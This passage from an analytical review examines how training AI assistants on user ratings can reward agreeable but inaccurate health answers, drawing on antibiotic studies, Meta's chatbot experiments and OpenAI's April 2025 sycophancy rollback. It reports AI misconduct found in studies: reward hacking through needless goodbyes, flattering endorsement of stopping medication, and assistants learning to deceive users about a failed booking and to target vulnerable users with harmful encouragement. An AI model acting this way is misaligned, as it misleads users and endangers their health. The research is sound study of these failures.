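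*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by including only adults diagnosed with bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection and excluding anyone with another condition that might justify antibiotics. Of the 47,695 visits patients rated, 7,074 ended with an antibiotic the patient should not have received.

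Patients gave five stars to 97.7% of visits with an antibiotic, 95.6% with another prescription, such as a cough medicine or nasal spray, and 92.4% with no prescription. After adjusting for the diagnosis and the characteristics of patients and doctors, the odds of five stars were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription. If we count every visit without an antibiotic as correctly treated, the correlation between correct treatment and five stars is about −0.05.

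Kambam and colleagues question whether such a small difference is meaningful, since over 92% of patients in every group gave five stars. It may well not matter to someone choosing a doctor, but training depends on differences between ratings, and the low ratings differed much more. Patients gave one star to 2.4% of visits with no prescription and 0.1% of visits with an antibiotic. A company that relied mainly on complaints would therefore conclude that not prescribing was a mistake.

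All the doctors in the study had been trained in when to prescribe antibiotics and how to explain a refusal. Their prescribing rates were far below published figures for telemedicine, and their ratings were high. NEJM Journal Watch describes an earlier study of 8,437 telemedicine visits for respiratory infections, 66% of which ended with antibiotics. Patients in both studies preferred doctors who prescribed, but the association was stronger in the earlier one. Better explanations may have reduced how much ratings fell when doctors correctly refused antibiotics, though the later study also covered fewer conditions and a different period.

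The share of five-star ratings was five percentage points higher when patients got an antibiotic than when they got nothing, and a nasal spray raised it by about three points. Many patients apparently wanted help with their symptoms more than they wanted a particular drug. Visits averaged nine minutes, and each additional minute was associated with 3% higher odds of five stars, so a doctor would need to spend about half an hour more to match the effect of an antibiotic.

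In the same data, patients with bronchitis were more likely to give five stars than patients with an upper respiratory infection. The researchers suggest that a more serious-sounding diagnosis made patients feel that the doctor had believed them. Patients therefore do not always prefer reassurance, and an assistant trained on user approval could learn to exaggerate a minor illness for one user and play down a serious illness for another.

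Telemedicine doctors chose whom to give antibiotics to, so the patients who got them may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't see. Trials of delayed prescriptions, which patients should use only if the illness doesn't improve, deal with this by assigning patients at random. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* lists three trials that compared delayed with immediate prescriptions. Satisfaction was 96% with a delayed prescription and 94% with an immediate one in the first trial, 93% and 96% in the second, and 77% and 91% in the third. Only the 14-point difference in the third trial was statistically significant.

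Immediate prescriptions also made patients more likely to believe that antibiotics were effective for their illness. In the second trial, 87% of patients who got one believed this, compared with 60% of those who had to wait. In the third, it was 76% compared with 46%. Most of these illnesses get better without treatment, so patients who took the drug straight away would naturally credit it. The review's figures for re-consultation were also higher with immediate prescriptions, at 79% compared with 57% in the second trial and 83% compared with 63% in the third. Feedback based on return visits would therefore have favored immediate prescriptions, which led patients to rely on a drug they probably didn't need.

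Reducing prescriptions doesn't have to reduce satisfaction. *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care*, another systematic review, includes a trial of an effort to reduce prescribing in which 76.3% of patients in the intervention group were at least very satisfied, compared with 63.2% in the control group. But *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care* reports that patients were less satisfied at practices that prescribed few antibiotics. The same review found that patients who received information and reassurance tended to be highly satisfied, which may explain why only some practices can refuse antibiotics without annoying people.

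### When the welcome answer is wrong

The clearest evidence on who objects to being refused antibiotics comes from *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of adults with a cough in several countries. Overall, 95% of patients were satisfied, and those who got antibiotics were no more satisfied than those who didn't. But patients who had hoped for antibiotics and didn't get them had 0.39 times the odds of being satisfied, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.90).

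Whether approval and accuracy conflict therefore depends on the person as well as the question. A question is conflicting for someone when the answer they hope for is wrong. The first two questions below come from the HealthTap set that Shekar and colleagues used.

| Question | What the person may hope to hear | What a correct answer would be |
|---|---|---|
| How should I tape my fingers to prevent injuries? | A method that works | A method that works |
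| My baby has a cough but is feeding well and has no fever. When should I worry? | It is probably nothing serious | It is probably nothing serious, but certain signs need a doctor |
| Can I get antibiotics for this cold? | Yes | No |
| My blood pressure is normal now. Can I stop the tablets? | Yes | Usually not, because the tablets may be what keeps it normal |
| My chest goes tight on the stairs. Is it just stress? | Yes | It may be angina, which needs an urgent appointment |

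When the answers agree, the main problem is that users can't always tell whether the assistant was right. Someone who tapes their fingers badly will find out during the next match, long after clicking thumbs-up. Users' ratings will contain a lot of error, but most of it should be random. Random errors cancel out over millions of clicks, so even a correlation of 0.1 can be useful to a company with that much data.

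When people prefer a less accurate answer, collecting more ratings doesn't help. If people who hope for antibiotics consistently dislike a refusal, a million ratings will only measure that dislike more precisely. The company would need a different kind of feedback, or a way to identify these questions and exclude their ratings.

They are hard to identify, since two people can type the same words and hope for different answers. Even in person, doctors are poor at sensing a patient's reaction. In the cough study, clinicians' guesses about whether a patient was satisfied matched the patient's own answer 89% of the time, but almost all of that agreement was due to chance, because nearly everyone was satisfied. An assistant may have more evidence when a user phrases a question to suggest the answer, as the man on the stairs does.

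We also don't know how common conflicting questions are. Even for antibiotics, the share of patients who expected them ranged from 10% to 74% in the studies covered by *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*. The lowest figure came from patients in China, who mostly wanted symptom relief or worried about how serious their illness was. So an assistant could face few conflicts over antibiotics in one country and many in another.

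Nearly all the evidence on how people rate accurate but unwelcome answers concerns antibiotics. People would probably also give lower ratings to an answer that tells them to keep taking a medicine they dislike, or that they may have a disease they fear. The effect could be larger than for antibiotics, because being refused an antibiotic does most patients little harm, while a diagnosis of heart disease can change someone's life. It could also be smaller, because people who fear a serious disease may value an honest warning.

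### The missing measurement

A company could settle the matter by taking real health questions, generating accurate and inaccurate answers to each, and comparing how the people who asked the questions rated the answers. Physicians who knew neither the source of an answer nor the user's rating would score it for accuracy.

Comparing answers to the same question is essential, because an average across different questions can be misleading. Suppose 90% of answers about minor injuries are accurate, and users give a thumbs-up to 30% of both accurate and inaccurate ones. Half the answers about antibiotics are accurate, and users give a thumbs-up to 5% of the accurate ones and 15% of the inaccurate ones. With equal numbers of answers on each topic, accurate answers would get a thumbs-up 21% of the time and inaccurate ones 17.5%. Users would seem to prefer accurate answers, even though on antibiotics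 they approved of inaccurate ones three times as often. Methods such as best-of-n selection choose between answers to the same question, so users' preferences within each question affect training.

No study combines physicians' scores, several AI answers to each question, and feedback from real users. Shekar and colleagues had physicians' scores, but only one AI answer per question, and their raters weren't patients. Sharma and colleagues recorded real users' clicks, without physicians' scores or alternative answers. The telemedicine data are perhaps the nearest equivalent, since some patients with the same complaint got the right treatment and others the wrong one, but they rated the human doctors who treated them, not AI answers.

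The full experiment raises an ethical problem, because a company can't knowingly give a patient a dangerous answer to see whether they like it. The company could instead study answers its assistant has already given. Physicians could score a sample of rated health conversations without seeing the ratings. The company could then compare scores and ratings among conversations that ask nearly the same thing, such as whether a cold needs antibiotics. Users who rate answers may differ from those who don't, but training on ratings has the same limitation, so the result would still describe the signal the company uses.

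## What happens to an assistant trained on users' reactions?

An assistant trained on users' reactions gets more of those reactions, mainly by becoming warmer and more agreeable. When Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions, it received more of them, but its helpfulness score fell. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to ChatGPT's training in April 2025 and had to withdraw the update within days. Neither company has shown how this training affected the accuracy of health answers, so the consequences for medicine have to be inferred.

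### Meta's experiment with hearts

Companies usually pay trained annotators to judge answers by written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that this teaches an assistant what researchers think people should want, and that users have aims the guidelines don't cover. Their argument is strongest on matters of taste, such as how warm a birthday message should be, because the user is the best judge of that. It is much weaker on medical questions, such as whether chest tightness is angina. The team claimed only that heart reactions are a practical stand-in for true satisfaction.

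Users gave the hearts mostly in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, often to end a chat on a friendly note. They also gave hearts to factual answers they seemed to think were correct. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that the model would probably help only with tone and style.

That is the paper's most relevant result for health, because the reward model could predict hearts well, as it was trained to do, without much factual knowledge. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. The model was small, though, and a larger one with more medical knowledge might have picked up a connection between hearts and accuracy that this one missed.

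The reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, since people rarely add a heart when they don't get what they asked for. The team tried to remove such examples with a simple safety filter, but it made little difference. They then relied on the separate safety score to compensate.

Meta randomly assigned users to one of its three versions of the assistant, which differed only in the weight on hearts.

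| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from live users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on a separate test | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rise in hearts is small in absolute terms. The baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts per million messages, and the aggressive version about 1,280. The training that produced this increase changed how the assistant talked to everyone.

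The 28% increase is solid, but the 9.7% increase is less certain (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 18.7%). That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent when one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking of answers unchanged but shrink the 16% fall to about 2%. The gap between two scores is more meaningful. Under the standard formula for this type of reward model, a gap of 0.25 gives the baseline's answer about a 56% chance of being preferred to the aggressive version's. That is a modest loss on a typical question, though an average could hide larger losses on some subjects.

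Some of that loss may have come from training less on helpfulness, not directly from hearts. Giving hearts a weight of 0.3 cuts the helpfulness score's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%, and the team attributes the trade-off to a limited training budget. To separate the two explanations, Meta would have needed another version that spent the same share of training on something unrelated to hearts.

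### Saying goodbye to earn a heart

The aggressive version also showed reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving the quality it was meant to measure. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often added a heart at the end of a good conversation. The assistant learned to say goodbye more often, even when the user wasn't leaving. In one example, a user greeted it and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, the user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time.

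These goodbyes are the most visible failure, but they probably produced few of the extra hearts. Even if every additional "bye" had doubled a message's chance of a heart, the total would have risen by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, most likely the change in tone. The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. Among the ten most common uses of the chatbot, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

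Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The team counted questions at the end of an answer, such as "How can I help you further?", so we can't tell whether the assistant asked for less of the information it needed.

Han and colleagues also checked whether a reward model can learn from reactions to single answers, since users rarely compare two answers to the same question. They took an existing set of paired answers, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. It was only about 3% less accurate at ranking answers than a model trained on the full pairs. But discarding answers at random made good and bad ratings equally likely for every question. In real logs, a chat about friendship gets more hearts than a question about a rash, so a reward model can learn to score answers by their subject.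 The experiment could not test for this problem.

### When engagement was the goal

Meta went further with the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, explicitly training the model behind them to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of that model. Meta measured breadth, or how regularly people used the characters during a week, and depth, or how much they used them if they used them at all.

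Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. People were using these characters for entertainment and company, so the results are weak evidence of what they would want from a medical answer.

Meta trained the main reward model on the choices of annotators, who compared pairs of answers and picked the more engaging one. Meta also built smaller models that predicted users' behaviour, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

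Version 12 was the exception. When Meta tried it on live users, breadth was almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Before release, a reward model built on public conversations had scored its answers higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, built on conversations with internal testers, had scored them higher only 43.7% of the time.

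As training pushes an assistant towards higher scores, its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from, and the scores become less reliable. Meta's reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the latest comparisons in its own data, but on only 57.2% of those in the next batch, from October. Choosing at random would give 50%.

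Meta's heart score closely matched hearts from live users, but in versions that had not been trained to raise that score. Version 12 is evidence that a score can stop predicting behaviour well once a company starts training on it.

Version 12 is weaker evidence against thumbs-ups specifically. The preference that rose to 70.7% came from a model of annotators' choices, and Nie and colleagues do not make clear how much the models of user behaviour contributed to version 12's training. Emojis do not obviously explain the failure either, because they became much more common in both version 12 and version 11, and version 11 increased depth by 18.2%.

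Meta now aims for a preference rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a danger sign. The next three versions kept to this limit, and engagement rose again. The limit is a sensible precaution, but it is based on one failure, and nobody knows whether it would suit an assistant that answers medical questions.

### Four biases in users' ratings

Nie and colleagues found four biases in the models that predict users' reactions. The team did not study how these biases could affect health answers, so the last column of the table gives my inference for each.

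| Bias | What happened in Meta's data | Possible effect on health answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the final answer | The assistant asks less about symptoms |
| Ending bias | Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common | A warm sign-off earns more than good advice |
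| Uneven ratios | Some kinds of conversation got a much higher share of positive ratings than others | The score depends on the subject more than on the answer |
| Confounding context | The models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier | A wrong answer scores well because the user was already happy |

The uneven ratios and the user's earlier mood matter less when a company compares several drafts of the same reply, since the drafts share the same subject and prior conversation. The other two biases remain, because one draft can ask a question or add a friendly goodbye while another doesn't.

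Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Meta kept the models of user behaviour out of direct reinforcement learning. It used the models for thumbs-ups and continued conversations as extra scores when ranking sample answers, then trained on the best samples. This limits the damage because the ratings are used sparingly, alongside a stronger score, but they still affect training. Choosing the highest-scoring sample is best-of-n selection, and Han and colleagues' assistant learned to say goodbye through repeated rounds of it.

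Correcting the reward may also leave an existing habit in place. In one test, Meta removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so the assistant could gain nothing by adding more. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the assistant copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. If agreement spreads the same way, an assistant that has already agreed with a patient several times may keep agreeing even when the reward doesn't favor agreement.

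### Fewer questions about symptoms

Neither Meta report measured the accuracy of health answers. The closest measure is a set of standard exams that Nie and colleagues gave to version 7. It scored 39.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 46.7% for the Llama model it was based on. But version 7 came before the public launch, so large-scale training on the public's reactions can't have caused this loss.

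We can still infer that the delayed-feedback bias would matter in medicine, because the right answer often depends on the patient's history. Suppose the man on the stairs writes only that his chest feels tight and asks whether it is stress. A doctor would first ask whether the tightness comes on with effort and eases with rest.

Suppose 10% of people in his position would give a thumbs-up to an immediate answer. If the assistant asked about effort first, only 2% would give a thumbs-up to the question, but 20% would give one to the better answer that followed. The conversation with the question would get more approval overall. But Meta's systems scored each message separately, so training would favour the immediate answer, at 10%, over the question, at 2%, as the first reply.

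A company could give an assistant's earlier question some credit for a later thumbs-up. It would then be harder to tell which message led to the rating, and a pointless question early in a good conversation would get credit too. An assistant that skips useful questions could miss important symptoms, since Bean and colleagues found that people using chatbots often left them out.

### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

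OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-known case of a company training on user ratings and regretting it. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

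Before the release, the standard tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the favourable results against a few testers' impressions. It released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

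For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article reports that several candidate versions of ChatGPT reached A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and was too eager to keep them talking. Both engagement signals, approval and return visits, therefore favoured a version that OpenAI soon withdrew.

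OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The A/B testers had liked the model, but complaints about its flattery had spread quickly over the weekend. Both reactions could be genuine, because an A/B test averages many ordinary exchanges, in which a little extra praise is pleasant, while the complaints drew attention to cases where praise was absurd or dangerous, such as the encouragement one user got for a café that would serve soggy cereal.

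*Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, a BBC News report by Gerken, describes the most serious health example, in which a Reddit user said that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking their medication. The user quoted ChatGPT as replying, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) also reported replies of this kind. Both outlets relied on Reddit posts, and OpenAI declined to comment on the case to the BBC. The posts show that people reported such answers, but they don't show how common the answers were or whether the older version would have given them too.

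OpenAI's safety checks covered high-stakes subjects, including health, but did not stop the release. A test made up of medical questions could easily miss this failure, because someone who says they have stopped taking their tablets may be looking for approval rather than asking a question.

It is unclear how much of the problem the thumbs data caused. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined the model found that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs reward, which would settle the question.

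The March version that OpenAI restored was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI replaced it as the default in August 2025 with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. OpenAI still faced strong commercial pressure to increase user approval, even though it knew that approval had misled it before. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

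OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and take its expert testers' impressions more seriously, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

### Experiments with simulated users

Before the ChatGPT episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that this kind of training could go badly wrong. Experimenting on real patients would be unethical, so the researchers used language models to play the users. They started with a small Llama 3 model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers collected thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. They then trained it to produce more of the answers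 that users liked.

The scenarios included people tempted to abuse drugs who wanted encouragement, and people unsure whether to try smoking. In another scenario, an assistant failed to book a ticket, and users tended to react badly when it admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to encourage drug abuse, leave out the drawbacks of risky choices and lie about having booked the ticket.

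The researchers wrote the simulated users to reward some of these behaviours, so it isn't surprising that the assistant learned them. The therapy scenario is more interesting because only 2% of users liked harmful encouragement, yet the assistant learned to give it to them while behaving well with everyone else.

As with the 1,000 people who described chest tightness, an assistant that can tell users apart earns more approval than one that gives everyone the same answer. Giving everyone good advice would please 980 users in 1,000, and encouraging the other 20 instead would please them too. The assistant still learned to target gullible simulated users when the researchers removed the explicit statement that they were gullible, although the users' backgrounds contained clues, such as a description of someone who is easily convinced.

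Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. An A/B test would probably give good results too, since 98% of users would see normal answers and the rest would be pleased. In health, the targeted group might be people who want permission to stop a treatment.

The safeguards gave only partial protection. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, though, the assistant stopped lying and instead talked users out of their trip, which was harder for the filter to catch. The filter was a small model from 2024, and current models would probably catch more.

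Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no real users and that some of their scenarios were unrealistic. Their experiment is good evidence of what an assistant can learn if some users reward harmful responses, but it doesn't show how many real patients do so or how often a commercial assistant would learn to identify them.

### Later evidence on agreement and warmth

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, suggests that ordinary preference data pushes an assistant only weakly towards agreeing with the user. The study examined three collections of human choices between AI answers, using an AI grader to judge how strongly each answer agreed with the user. The most relevant collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two answers to their own question.

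The more agreeable answer won in 28.4% of the comparisons and lost in 19.8%, and the two were equally agreeable in the rest. When they differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one therefore won 59% of the time. Much of this preference is harmless, because it was often strongest where the user was right and agreeing was appropriate. The two answers also usually came from different models, so voters may have liked the winner for some other reason.

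The results are less reassuring for serious subjects. In Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of agreeable answers grew from 7.8 percentage points when little was at stake to 16.3 points when the stakes were high. Among paid workers pretending to be users, it shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9. Real users may want agreement more when an answer matters to them, which would be a problem for health answers, but the difference between the two groups could also come from the questions in each collection.

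Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that replacing users with an AI judge doesn't automatically prevent inappropriate agreement. A small model trained with grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played those values down. The team had deliberately picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and values chosen at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

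Information about the user had a bigger effect than that training did. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. An assistant that remembers that a patient dislikes tablets could use this to explain the alternatives better, or to tell the patient what they want to hear.

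Warmth can also reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested models trained directly to sound warmer, without user ratings. The warm models' error rate was 7.6 percentage points higher on ordinary questions and 11.0 points higher when the user had stated a belief. Training on heart reactions also made Meta's assistant warmer, so it could have made the assistant less accurate too, although Meta's assistant may have changed less and the two experiments used different training methods.

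### Corrections in users' own words

Users' reactions can still contain useful information, especially when people explain what was wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to revise faulty answers with and without users' comments. In one test, an AI model added errors to good answers and wrote the feedback itself. The larger of two models fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The smaller one fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

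The larger model dealt with the problem in 89% of cases when it saw users' comments from real conversations, compared with 70% when it didn't. The smaller model improved from 26% to 53%. An AI judge often missed these improvements. When only the revision made with the comment fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Some users evidently spotted faults that a strong AI model missed.

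Patients also know things the assistant doesn't. A correction such as "you forgot that I'm allergic to penicillin" is a much more useful signal than a thumbs-down, and a company could learn from it without rewarding the assistant for being liked.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured whether the revised answer did what the user asked for, and users can be wrong. If a patient insisted that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant gave in, the revised answer would count as a success. In the test with planted errors, the feedback was accurate by design. For the real conversations, they used an AI model to remove comments that reflected only personal taste, which left about half. The automatic scores for these conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. They also tested revisions of single answers, so they have not shown what would happen if a company trained an assistant on such comments.

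### What the companies say in 2026

The large AI companies still train on what users do. OpenAI's data policy, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. This covers much more than ratings. A company can use a conversation as a source of realistic questions, or as an example for staff to correct, without rewarding the assistant for pleasing the user. So the policy doesn't show how much a thumbs-up now counts in training, which was the difference between Meta's moderate and aggressive versions.

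Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that human feedback is still central to training assistants after the initial stage, although companies now also use synthetic data based on written principles. They warned that most preference data captures what people want in the short term, so training on it may not serve people's long-term interests. "Human feedback" includes paid annotators' judgements as well as users' clicks, and the researchers don't say how Anthropic weighs the two.

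The same researchers found that between late 2024 and late 2025, a growing share of rated conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions, especially after May 2025. They don't know whether the models changed, the users changed, or only the set of users who left ratings changed. A company that trains on these ratings would be learning from a different mix of conversations each year, even if it kept the same thumbs-up button and gave it the same weight in training.

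Meta's researchers have become more cautious, at least in their work on its AI characters. In July 2025, Han and colleagues proposed moving from hearts to signals such as retention and trust. By March 2026, Nie and colleagues were using thumbs-ups only to help rank sample answers, and they called the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

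## How far must ratings and accuracy diverge before training goes wrong?

Ratings and accuracy don't have to diverge far for training to go wrong. If a company selects answers by user approval alone, any negative correlation between approval and accuracy makes the answers less accurate on average, although a weak one does little damage at first. If the company combines approval with a better measure of accuracy, approval can do harm even when its correlation with accuracy is positive, because it dilutes the better measure. Nobody has published this correlation for health answers, so any calculation has to assume a value.

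### Noise and bias

Collecting more ratings averages out random errors (noise) but not consistent errors (bias), so a company that collects more biased ratings only becomes more certain of the wrong result.

Suppose a company compares two answers to a question and picks the one with the higher thumbs-up rate. Users give a thumbs-up to the accurate answer 12% of the time and to the inaccurate one 10% of the time. With 100 ratings of each, the inaccurate answer will come out ahead by chance about a third of the time. With 10,000 ratings of each, this will almost never happen. If the rates are swapped, so that users slightly prefer the inaccurate answer, the company will still pick the accurate one by luck about a third of the time with 100 ratings of each, but with 10,000 it will almost always pick the inaccurate one.

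Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that training can still work when random errors reverse about a third of the labels. They trained small reward models to imitate the preferences of a much larger one, which stood in for the truth, using up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. Selecting answers with the small models worked better as the data grew, and the gains followed nearly the same curve with or without the errors. The curve is flat because the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%.

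Those labels were correct apart from random errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies bias without that noise by assuming unlimited ratings and a reward model that reproduces them perfectly. It proves that best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n drafts, makes a trait more common when drafts with that trait are overrepresented among the top scorers. The change in how often the trait appears equals n times the covariance between the trait and U^(n−1), where U is the share of the assistant's possible answers that score no higher than the draft. If users prefer answers that agree with them, selecting answers with a perfect model of their preferences will make the assistant agree with them more often.

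The reward model can only choose among drafts the assistant writes, so an assistant that rarely writes wrong answers has some protection. If 1% of its drafts wrongly reassure a patient, and the reward model always scores those highest, best-of-4 selection shows a wrong answer about 4% of the time. This rises to about 15% with 16 drafts and 63% with 100.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the question's false assumption will prefer an answer that confirms it. They did not test this, but every thumbs-up in a chat comes from the person who asked. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines whether raters' state when they judge also biases their ratings. Many people ask health questions while they are ill or frightened, so any effect this has on their ratings would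 not average out.

Disappointing results from training on user feedback don't show whether the feedback is noisy or biased. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on feedback from real conversations improved scores on one benchmark but not on a harder one. Either noise or bias could explain this, but collecting more feedback would reduce only the noise.

### An illustrative calculation

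The nutrition study of retweeted articles provides a starting number, but it measured retweets and a checklist score instead of thumbs-ups and accuracy. Anything derived from that number is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate for any real assistant.

The study's test statistic, U = 87,475, means that the retweeted article scored higher in 44.4% of the 197,046 possible pairs of one retweeted and one unretweeted article, counting ties as half. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the retweeted articles scored 0.2 standard deviations lower on average. Since 27% of the articles had a retweet, that gap is equivalent to a correlation of −0.09.

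Suppose that approval and accuracy vary across an assistant's drafts and are jointly normal, so each follows a normal curve and average accuracy changes in a straight line as approval rises. The draft with the highest approval out of four will, on average, be 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for approval. Its expected accuracy, in standard deviations, is therefore 1.03 times the correlation above the mean, or below it if the correlation is negative.

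| Drafts (n) | Approval of the selected draft | Change in accuracy if the correlation is −0.09 | Change in accuracy if the correlation is +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.03 | −0.09 | +0.31 |
| 16 | +1.77 | −0.16 | +0.53 |
| 100 | +2.51 | −0.23 | +0.75 |

*Illustrative figures, in standard deviations.*

A loss of 0.16 standard deviations would move a typical answer from the middle of the assistant's range to about the 44th percentile for accuracy, while a gain of 0.53 would move it to about the 70th. A correlation as weak as −0.09 therefore does little harm in one round of selection. But training repeats the selection, and ten rounds of best-of-4 with the same effect each time would lower accuracy by 0.93 standard deviations, taking a typical answer to about the 18th percentile of the original range. Real training would not keep the spread and the correlation constant for ten rounds, so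 this calculation shows only how a small bias can accumulate.

### Combining approval with an expert score

Companies rarely train on approval alone. Suppose an expert score has a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy, approval has a correlation of r with accuracy, and the two scores are independent and on the same scale. If a company adds w times the approval score to the expert score, the combined score's correlation with accuracy is (0.6 + wr)/√(1 + w²).

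Realistic values for w are 0.14 and 0.43. These come from dividing each of Meta's two weights on hearts by its weight on helpfulness, although Meta did not add the heart and helpfulness scores together for the same answer.

| Weight on approval (w) | Combined correlation if r = −0.09 | Combined correlation if r = +0.2 | Lowest r that does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | |
| 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
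| 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

*Illustrative figures.*

The last column is the closest this model comes to a threshold. If approval has 0.43 times the weight of the expert score, its correlation with accuracy must be at least 0.12 to avoid making selection worse. People's ratings of GPT-3's health answers had a correlation of roughly 0.1 with accuracy, which would slightly improve selection at a weight of 0.14 and slightly worsen it at 0.43.

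When user approval is weighted heavily, most of the drop in correlation with accuracy comes from diluting the expert score. If approval correlates with accuracy at r = −0.09, weighting the two equally lowers the correlation from 0.60 for the expert score alone to 0.36. It would still fall to 0.42 if approval were unrelated to accuracy. If r = +0.2, the best weight for approval is 0.33 relative to the expert score, which raises the correlation to 0.63, but any weight above 0.75 is worse than using the expert score alone.

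Assuming that approval and the expert score are independent favors approval, because when they overlap, the expert score already contains some of the information in approval. Han and colleagues found that hearts generally correlated positively with helpfulness but negatively with safety. If approval and the expert score had a correlation of 0.3, approval would need a correlation with accuracy above 0.18 for even a tiny weight to help. That threshold is 0.3 times the expert score's own correlation with accuracy, 0.6.

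### Harm that an average hides

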